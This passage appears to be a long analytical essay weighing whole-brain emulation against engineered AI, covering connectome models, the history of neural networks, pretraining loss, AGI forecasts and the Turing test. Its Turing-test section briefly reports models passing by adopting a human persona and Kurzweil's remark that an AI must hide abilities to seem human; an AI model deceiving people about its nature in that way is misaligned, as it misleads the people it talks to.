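Neither project had a connectome to copy, so their failures are weaker evidence against the copying thesis than critics sometimes suggest. They do count against the related hope that enough detail about typical neurons would make up for not knowing how a particular brain is connected. A reviewer of the paper by Brunton and colleagues draws a broader lesson from Blue Brain, that it is generally unclear in advance which biological quantities to measure, or in how much detail.

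### What human-scale simulations leave out

"Human-scale" describes the number of neurons in a model and little else. The largest example is the Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons. Its wiring comes from brain scans of one of the researchers, which divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing roughly two million neurons on average. The scans suggest how strongly two cubes are linked, but the researchers had to guess which neurons connect. Schons adds that they gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few.

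The researchers adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled fMRI scans of a person judging pictures. The two signals then had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. That is a reasonable fit, but the model had been tuned to this kind of data, and fMRI can't show whether any one neuron behaves correctly. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which is far too short to test lasting memory.

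An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum had 68 billion neurons, connected according to the probability that cells at a given distance are linked. The researchers tested it on a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The firing rate of one important type of neuron varied between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the 20 to 100 range found in various animals. Many incorrect models could pass such a loose test. These projects helped show whether supercomputers can handle so many neurons, but they weren't attempts to copy a person's brain.

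### Whether structure predicts function

The models differ most in how their builders filled in what the wiring didn't show:

| Model | Source of the wiring | How researchers set the missing values | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly feeding and grooming | Whole-brain connectome | One number, fitted to a known feeding response | Agreed with 91% of 164 experimental tests |
| Zebrafish eye control | Map of about 3,000 neurons | Synapse counts and earlier experiments | Predicted responses recorded in 20 fish |
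| Fly motion vision | Two partial maps | Training on an assumed task | Reproduced known responses of individual cell types |
| BAAIWorm | Worm connectome | Fitting to recordings of brain activity | Moves towards a chemical |
| Blue Brain rat cortex | Inferred from cell shapes | Recordings from slices | Resembles activity in living rats |
| Fudan human brain | Estimated from brain scans | Fitting to fMRI | Matches the fMRI signal fairly well |

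In the fly's feeding circuit and the zebrafish's eye circuit, models built from wiring and a few general rules predicted results they had not been fitted to. This supports copying, and a connectome is probably more informative than some critics think. But both teams chose circuits whose purpose was already known, and they used that knowledge to decide which neurons to stimulate and which outputs to check. They needed it much less to build the models than to test them, which fits Koene's later view.

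Researchers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still can't reproduce most of its behaviour, which looks like the strongest evidence against copying. Schons replies that the main thing missing is data. Computers from the 1980s could have run a simple worm model, but nobody had the measurements to set its values correctly. This defence is good but incomplete. Nobody could have worked out from a theory of how worms make decisions whether a given synapse excites or inhibits, and the fly model did well partly because software could supply that information.

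The defence is weaker if its supporters can always ask for more data after a failure. They need to say in advance which measurements would be enough, and they currently can't.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes stimulating neurons to map how strongly each one influences the others, but testing only pairs connected by a synapse. This map is called an effectome. A fly brain's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion possible pairs, of which only about 0.01%, or around two million, have a synapse between them. The shortcut assumes that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, but in the worm, Randi's experiment found many signals that travel outside the wiring. If flies use neuropeptides in the same way, researchers would miss important effects without knowing it.

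### What would settle the question

Carboncopies, a non-profit that Koene helped to found, argues that a proper test of the fly model must check whether its neurons reproduce known patterns, such as the rhythms that drive movement, because realistic behavior alone isn't enough. The worm is small enough for a very demanding version of this test. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in the worm to find out how it responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

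Suppose researchers used those measurements, together with the wiring and a map of neuropeptides and their receptors, to build a model of the whole worm. They would set every value from measurements of the parts, without training the model on the worm's behaviour or using knowledge of what any circuit is for. Then, without changing the model further, they would use it to predict how the worm responds to food, heat and touch, and what happens when combinations of neurons that nobody has tried before are stimulated. For comparison, they would run the same tests on a model with scrambled wiring and on a trained network with no worm wiring.

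If the copy clearly beat both, and its builders still couldn't explain how it chose what to do, the copying thesis would be true for at least one animal. If the copy failed with all this data but worked once researchers added assumptions about what its circuits compute, that would strongly support the function-first view. If the scrambled worm did as well as the copy, the tests would be too easy.

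Flies would allow researchers to test whether a model can reproduce the behavior of one individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could record one fly's habits, map its nervous system, and ask a second team to predict the habits from the map alone. A model of a typical fly couldn't do this. A harder test for either animal would be whether a model of it could learn something new, such as approaching an unfamiliar smell after encountering it with food, using plasticity rules measured in real synapses.

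## How far engineered AI depended on the brain and on theory

Researchers still can't get a model of a worm's 302 neurons to learn, but engineers have built systems that write software and prove theorems. The engineers borrowed a few early ideas from brain research and took most of their methods from elsewhere. Their success gives little support to any of the three positions, because they did not get there by copying the brain, working from a theory of intelligence or finding a way to learn from little data.

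### Ideas taken from brain research

The artificial neuron began as a theory of biological neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that a neuron either fires or stays silent, depending on whether enough of its inputs are active. Such a unit can do logic. With two inputs, it computes AND if both must be active and OR if one is enough. Engineers kept this simple unit because it was useful, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the science historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems. The same article says that an artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

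Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, unveiled in 1958, could learn. It read punched cards and predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or right. Quanta Magazine traces its learning to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed in 1949 that connections in the brain grow stronger with use. Rosenblatt took from Hebb the idea that learning means adjusting connections, but the perceptron adjusted them according to whether its answer was correct, which Hebb's rule doesn't require.

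Computer vision is the clearest case of AI borrowing from the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some responded to a line at one angle in one place, while others responded to the same line anywhere in a larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of neuron, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. These convolutional networks detect edges first and combine them into larger shapes, such as ears and faces. Unlike the brain, where separate synapses can't share their strengths, they use the same weights at every position in the image, which saves a lot of data and computing.

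It is less clear how much memory replay in AI owed to the brain. When a rat sleeps after exploring, cells in its hippocampus repeat some of their earlier activity. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis had planned in 2010 to look for the brain's algorithms, and the company's 2015 program for playing Atari games used something similar to this replay. The program stored its recent play and trained on random samples of it. Without replay, its score in the game *Breakout* fell from about 317 to about 10. DeepMind called the method biologically inspired, but Long-Ji Lin had already used it on simulated robots in 1992, two years before the best-known study of replay in sleeping rats.

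### A learning method that explained dopamine

In at least one important case, an idea travelled from machine learning to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, teaches a program to predict future reward. The program keeps an estimate V of the reward it expects from each situation, and after every step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

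Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program then raises or lowers its earlier estimate in proportion to δ.

Suppose a light comes on, a monkey then gets juice worth 1 unit, and γ is 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the unexpected light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light comes on. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

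Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. Before training, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice came. Afterwards they fired at the light instead, and went quiet when expected juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the neurons signal the error δ. The explanation is influential but still disputed. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued, from experiments on mice, that dopamine instead helps animals work out which earlier event caused a reward.

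Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto started from psychologists' experiments on how animals learn, which showed them what the animals did, but they hadn't examined the brain cells involved. Neuroscientists then used the finished algorithm to make sense of recordings that might otherwise have puzzled them. People who favour understanding function first usually expect brain research to supply the algorithm and engineers to use it, but here the order was reversed.

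### Methods that came from elsewhere

The gradient descent that trains modern networks depends on backpropagation, which efficiently calculates how each weight affects the error. The program works out how much each unit in the last layer contributed to the error, then uses those results to do the same for the layer before. Paul Werbos developed the method, and a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made it popular. According to Quanta Magazine, it wasn't directly based in neuroscience. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that brains don't seem able to do it, because the error has to travel backwards through connections of the same strength and synapses carry signals one way. Theorists have since suggested ways a brain could approximate backpropagation, but nobody has shown that it does.

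Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a translation system in 2017. For each token, the network calculates how relevant other tokens are and mixes in information from each in proportion. The designers called this "attention", but they didn't base it on human attention. They wanted a network that could process all the words in a sentence at once, because earlier designs processed them one after another and couldn't make full use of parallel chips. The physicist and neuroscientist Ganguli (2026) points out in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that the transformer is closely related to a modified version of John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, which Hopfield based on the physics of magnets. Researchers noticed that connection only after transformers were in wide use.

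Much of the later work on model design had equally practical aims. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, describe many of the most important changes as ways to make more computing power usable. Very large networks run out of memory or become unstable during training, and designers have spent years removing such obstacles.

The goal of predicting text came from information theory. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a passage and used their guesses to estimate how far English could be compressed. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that if a model assigns probability p to the actual next token, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token assigned a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one assigned 1% takes nearly seven. Training a model to predict better is therefore the same as training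 it to compress better.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton wrote that researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, and that these programs kept losing to general methods that used more computing, mainly search and learning. Chess programs that searched millions of positions beat programs based on how experts think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

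This is mostly right as history, although Sutton's examples are all methods that succeeded, and convolutional networks did so partly because their designers built in an assumption. Sutton also says little about data in the essay. People wrote or selected the data that language models learn from, and he has since criticised the models for relying on it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a similar account in *An Alien Mind*. He attributes progress mainly to computing power and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. He also credits Kurzweil with predicting when machines would begin to exceed people in important ways. That supports Kurzweil's computing trend, but not his expectation that scans and models of brain regions would supply the software. Pachocki may also overstate the role of computing in recent years, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026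 models with under 10²⁶ operations.

### Why trained networks fit none of the three positions

Engineers build a language model without copying brain tissue. They choose the number of layers and how they connect, set the starting weights at random, and use no measurements of a brain. The model still depends on brains because people wrote most of its training text. A defender of the copying thesis could call the model a copy of a kind, but it copies what brains produced rather than their parts and wiring.

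Developers also did not design these systems from a theory of intelligence. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He says there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, or apply what they learned to new situations. Developers have scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's average error from its size and the amount of data. But they fitted these formulas to experiments, and Ganguli notes that theorists have only recently explained the scaling law for data.

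The models also needed far more data than a person does. Ganguli calculates that someone would need about 240,000 years to read ten trillion words of training text. He asks readers to imagine teaching a child by repeatedly showing them a random sentence from the internet and telling them the next word. No child could learn much that way, which makes it more remarkable that a network can.

Developers specified a goal and a training procedure, then let optimisation find a mechanism. That mechanism can be far from anything a person would write. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A programmer would do this in one line. The network had learned to represent each number as angles on circles and to add them using trigonometric identities. The researchers knew exactly what the network was computing,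 but they had to reverse engineer its weights to find out how. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large model writes a proof.

### Whether choosing a goal counts as understanding

Someone who favours understanding function first can reply that the goal, "predict the next token", is itself a description of function, because it states what the system computes, in Marr's terms. Developers also had some theoretical grounds for choosing it. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter had argued for years that compression and intelligence are closely linked, and in 2006 he began offering prizes for compressing part of Wikipedia. The fly-vision model also supports the reply, because a simple guess about the circuit's task made up for many missing measurements.

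The reply is partly correct, because training can't start without a score to improve, but the score explains very little of what followed. Shannon had the same goal in 1951, and small networks trained on it produce poor text. Proofs and programs aren't part of the goal either, and nobody worked out from it when those abilities would appear. When OpenAI published its models' prediction errors next to what the models could do, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

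The function-first view also concerns what a brain computes. Kurzweil expected researchers to describe the brain's regions and then program their functions, and Byrnes wants to find the neocortex's learning rule. Choosing text prediction as a goal required neither. That goal only outlines a task, which turned out to require many abilities. Counting it as a theory of intelligence would make the function-first view almost impossible to refute. The more modest claim that engineers need some way to recognise success still holds, and it matters most for work that is hard to score.

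### Whether trained networks resemble brains

Networks built without brain data might still have arrived at the brain's methods. To test this, researchers usually give a person and a model the same sentences, record the person's brain activity, and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the activity of the model's units. They then test the formula on sentences they left out. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 preprint in which the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko's group found that different networks represent things in ways similar to each other and to the brain, which the group called "universality of representation". In another 2024 study, Fedorenko and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as much language as a child gets, predicted brain responses nearly as well as models trained on far more.

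These scores are easy to overrate. Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that in some widely used datasets, much of the apparent match comes from simple features such as a sentence's length and a word's position in it. In others, a formula could score well because brain activity changes slowly and neighbouring moments look alike. A network and a brain can also respond similarly to ordinary inputs but very differently to unusual ones. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated images and sounds that produced almost the same activity in a network as a natural example did, but people often couldn't recognise them at all.

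If the similarity between the networks and the brain holds up under stricter tests, it would suggest that understanding sentences leads very different systems to similar internal representations. That would encourage people looking for general principles of intelligence and make networks more useful for studying the brain. It wouldn't show that the two use the same procedure, because a formula fitted between them can match what each represents without matching how one step leads to the next, which an emulation has to do. It also wouldn't show that engineers needed neuroscience, since they trained most of these networks without it.

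### What the systems can do in late 2026

AI can now settle famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, mathematicians at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to a headline listed with Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI announced in early December that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a long-standing question about spheres.

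The systems also do longer practical work. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to company figures reported by 虎嗅网. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy said in Quanta Magazine's article that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and that adding biological detail would help. Models have since proved hard theorems without that detail, though it might still help with other things.

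Progress is less even where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, updated its measurements in November 2026 to include more open-ended tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One would expect this of systems made by optimising a score, because reinforcement learning works well when a program can immediately check whether a proof or a piece of code is correct. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, whose value may not be clear for years.

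Three other gaps matter for comparing the routes:

- **Data efficiency.** Models still need far more text than a child, and small-data labs and competitions have narrowed the gap only slightly.
- **Learning after deployment.** In ordinary use, a model's weights still don't change. Ramaswamy's group has proposed adding signals modelled on neuromodulators, the slower chemicals that adjust whole brain circuits, to help networks keep learning.
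- **Physical skill.** Robots can do well-defined jobs, but they are still less dexterous and adaptable than people in unfamiliar places. Text contains little information about forces and touch, and nobody has a collection of recorded movements as large as the internet's collection of writing.

Ganguli adds that AI is less robust than people, since imperceptible changes to an image can fool a classifier. It also uses far more energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a language model can take tens of megawatts.

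### Whether falling loss means better data efficiency

A sudden improvement in OpenAI's models during 2026 might seem to show that the data gap is closing. In Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI released a record of how well its base models, before any reinforcement learning, predict code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

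log-perplexity = −(1/T) × the sum of ln p over all T tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If a model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 40%, that token's value is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens, so lower is better.

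overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct token, which is e raised to minus the loss.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
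| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times faster. Techkoll gives METR's full range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and the two companies used different test data.

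The acceleration has several possible causes. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with much more computing power. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, which fits that account. He also mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

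Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The reverse also happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster but two broad capability indices showed no matching jump. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra tokens to reason before answering, which can raise test scores with little change in loss.

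Neither OpenAI's figures nor METR's analysis shows better data efficiency, because both plot loss against release date. Under the formula used earlier for predicting loss, loss falls if developers add parameters or training tokens, even if the model learns no more from each token. It may also fall on this test if they add more code to the training text. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would show whether OpenAI's newer models reach a lower loss with the same computation. To show better data efficiency, OpenAI would have to publish how many different tokens each model trained on, and newer models would have to reach the same loss with fewer.

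## Which route reaches general intelligence first

Most forecasters expect engineered AI to reach AGI about two decades before anyone emulates a human brain. The gap can disappear if AGI is defined as requiring much more than matching an ordinary person.

### Forecasts for emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the arrival date by generating 100,000 random scenarios. For each one, a program drew values for several uncertain quantities:

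- the level of detail the emulation needs, usually close to that of detailed electrical models of neurons
- the budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion
- the future price of computing, from curves that follow past prices and eventually level off
- the year when brain-scale scanning research begins, within 30 years of 2014
- the time needed to develop the scanner, about 10 years on average but with a wide spread
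- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a spread three times as wide

The level of detail, the budget and the price of computing together determine when a project can afford a big enough computer. An emulation then arrives when the last requirement is met:

arrival = latest of (affordable computer, scanner, neuroscience)

Suppose research begins in 2030, the scanner is ready in 2042, a big enough computer becomes affordable in 2055, and neuroscientists can interpret the scan by 2061. The emulation then arrives in 2061, and a faster scanner would not change that date.

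Among the scenarios that succeeded, half did so by 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% succeeded before 2040. Computing was the last requirement met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough.

Sandberg says readers should treat these predictions with great caution because most of the inputs are his own guesses. The result also depends heavily on the curve for computing prices. An older set of price data gave a median of 2059, while a steady exponential trend with no levelling off gave 2115.

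In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson objected that the version with the 2059 median made computing costs permanently stop falling by about 2040. He found it very implausible that artificial computers would stay more expensive than brains for eons. This is a good objection to the scenarios in which emulation never arrives. But removing this floor on costs doesn't bring the date forward, because costs fall more slowly in the coming decades under the steady trend that Sandberg tried instead.

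Computing looks like less of an obstacle to whole-brain emulation than it did in 2014, because an existing supercomputer might be able to hold a detailed copy of a brain. If so, when emulation arrives depends mostly on scanning and neuroscience, and Sandberg calls the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate.

Schons estimates that with about $100 million, researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a fruit fly or young zebrafish in three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take 10 years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until the late 2090s. The human emulation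 would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories, which would be enough for AGI but not for uploading.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* largely accepts these dates, but notes that the brain Schons describes still seems to have fixed synapses. A model that can't learn wouldn't count as AGI under most definitions, so an emulation that does count should arrive later.

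Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome has been far more optimistic. At a workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He suggested that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million, though later cost estimates are far higher.

### Forecasts for engineered AI

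In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, he said in November 2026 that the chance of reaching it before 2028 was over 50%, and provisionally put it at 65%.

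Both forecasts are personal judgements. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that benefits if people believe AGI is close, but they also see results before the public does.

The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics.

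The institute's 2050 date is slightly later than Schons's date for a human emulation, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the LessWrong memo's claim that forecasts for AGI and emulation have essentially no overlap, because the two milestones are very different. A perfect emulation of one ordinary brain in 2048 would only match a person, while the institute's milestone requires beating highly skilled lawyers, programmers, accountants and everyone else who works mainly with their mind. Schons's date is also optimistic and depends on earlier successes, while the institute's dates are medians.

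| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human brain emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 (middle half 2053–2080) | Random scenarios |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic human brain emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20–50 years later | Expert interviews and cost trends |
| LessWrong memo | 2026 | AGI | By 2046, probably 2031–2036 | Author's judgement |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | Personal judgement |
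| Legg | November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 | Personal judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | Beating top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047–2050 | Poll of experts and superforecasters |

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, Kurzweil first predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against him. The stake is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002).

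KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out a demanding version of the test. Three judges exchange typed messages with a computer and three people, spending two hours with each. At least two judges must take the computer for a human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people.

Researchers have mostly run much shorter tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

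In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge chat with a person and a program at the same time, again for five minutes, and then choose which was human. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would choose the program 50% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time.

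The gap between 73% and 36% suggests that passing depended heavily on acting. Kurzweil similarly wrote in 2024 that an AI has to hide some of its abilities to seem human. The Turing test has become a poor measure of AGI because a system can fail by being too fast or knowing too much, and can pass a short version of the test without being able to do most human work.

Five minutes is also far less than the bet's two hours. Kurzweil has refused to count weak passes. In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript of his own conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of doubtful claims.

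Forecasters on Metaculus have given an 85% chance that an AI will pass the bet's version of the Turing test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). A prediction market on Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, has put Kurzweil's chance at 60%. That market resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, declares him the winner, so someone must also organise the test.

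Kurzweil's date therefore looks very good. A program passed a short version of the test four years early, and if Hassabis is right, AGI in a much stronger sense will arrive around that date. Kurzweil's own idea of human-level intelligence also includes physical movement, where machines are still well behind humans.

Kurzweil was mostly wrong about how it would happen. He expected to win the bet because researchers would reverse-engineer the brain, but the programs that passed learned from text instead. The result offers little support for his argument as a whole, and none for copying the brain.

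### How brain research could speed up engineered AI

Research towards whole-brain emulation may help to produce another kind of AI first. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares AI designed from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular brain. It needs a good general understanding of how the brain works, and engineers can fill gaps in that understanding with any algorithm that does the same job. Because an emulation needs accurate details of everything that matters, research towards it is likely to be useful for brain-inspired AI before anyone completes an emulation.

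Eth also doubts that emulation is possible without nanoscale probes that can observe what happens inside synapses in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to infer much of this from dead tissue, but if Eth is right, emulation depends on an instrument nobody has built. Eth wanted researchers to develop such probes quickly. The probes would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, and Eth expected the two to arrive close together, so a gain of a few years could put emulation ahead. In 2026, engineered AI is so far ahead that a gain of a few years probably wouldn't change which route finishes first.

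*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the same effect is dangerous because it would bring AGI sooner, and AGI could wipe out humanity. In a comment on the post, Byrnes agreed that a project capable of emulating a person would probably produce dangerous knowledge along the way, but he defended mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks smaller studies already reveal most of what a map could show about how the cortex learns. A complete map would be more useful for studying innate drives, such as compassion, which he thinks depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. At the current rate of about ten groups a year, researchers would need centuries to characterise them all.

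The LessWrong memo tries to put a number on the effect. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million spent on emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

By this estimate, the spending would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year it is away. The memo's most pessimistic inputs give about four days. These are averages based on past progress, and they could be far too low for a project that discovered how the cortex learns. But such discoveries have been rare, and recent AI has relied very little on brain research, so the danger seems small at current levels of spending.

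### Why emulation would still take time after AGI

AI already helps emulation by tracing neurons and correcting the tracing. An AGI could also plan experiments, write the modelling software and control laboratory robots. But Schons doubts that this would speed up the whole process much, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

The LessWrong memo works out how long these steps would take if AGI already existed and money were no obstacle:

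1. **Learn the rules that neurons follow: 3 to 12 months.** The experiments use laboratory-grown neurons, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. The minimum is two batches, one to find the rules and another to check them.
2. **Test the method on a mouse: 2 to 4 months.** They scan a mouse brain, run the model and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. If something is wrong, each new attempt takes weeks or months.
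3. **Scan a human brain: 2 to 4 months.** Preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many machines are available.

The order is hard to change. Nobody can test a mouse model properly without the rules, and scanning a human brain destroys it, so researchers who missed an important molecule couldn't go back and measure it. The shortest times add up to seven months and the longest to 20. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than 12 as a realistic one. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys, which would add more time.

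AGI might shorten the first step by simulating synapses molecule by molecule instead of growing neurons. With current methods, one simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but better algorithms could reduce the cost. The memo's plan would still call for at least one batch of living neurons to check the results.

Even 20 months may be too short. Scanning a human brain in three months would require about 64,000 of the fast microscopes described earlier, and engineers haven't yet built one. The memo's estimate is best read as a minimum for a project that starts with everything it needs. The argument that emulation would take many months is stronger than the one that it would take only a year.

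### How copying could still come first, or still matter

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) argues for continuing to work on emulation in case engineered AI stalls. The argument starts from a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that effective computing power, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms, would grow about 100,000-fold in four years. In its best decades, Moore's law produced only a 10- to 30-fold increase. But a company can't keep multiplying its spending once a single computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, progress should become much slower.

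Koene argues that developers would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain. He wants researchers to study whole brains because intelligence may depend on how several algorithms work together, which a study of one region would miss. He also wants models based on the circuits in a scanned brain, so that researchers can follow a single thought from beginning to end.

This is a sensible reason to fund some brain research, but a weaker reason to copy the brain. If researchers found the missing idea, engineers could use it without finishing the emulation, as Eth's argument suggests. The stall also looks less likely than it did in 2024. Kaplan reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress at Anthropic, and the company's models have improved without the enormous training runs that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

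A long halt to AI development could also let emulation catch up. If governments stopped AI development in 2027, before AGI, people would have to build the emulation without AGI's help, and on Schons's optimistic dates the halt would have to last about 20 years. If governments allowed AGI but stopped anything more powerful, AGI could help, and a halt of a year or two might be enough. Emulation would then come after AGI, but it might still matter.

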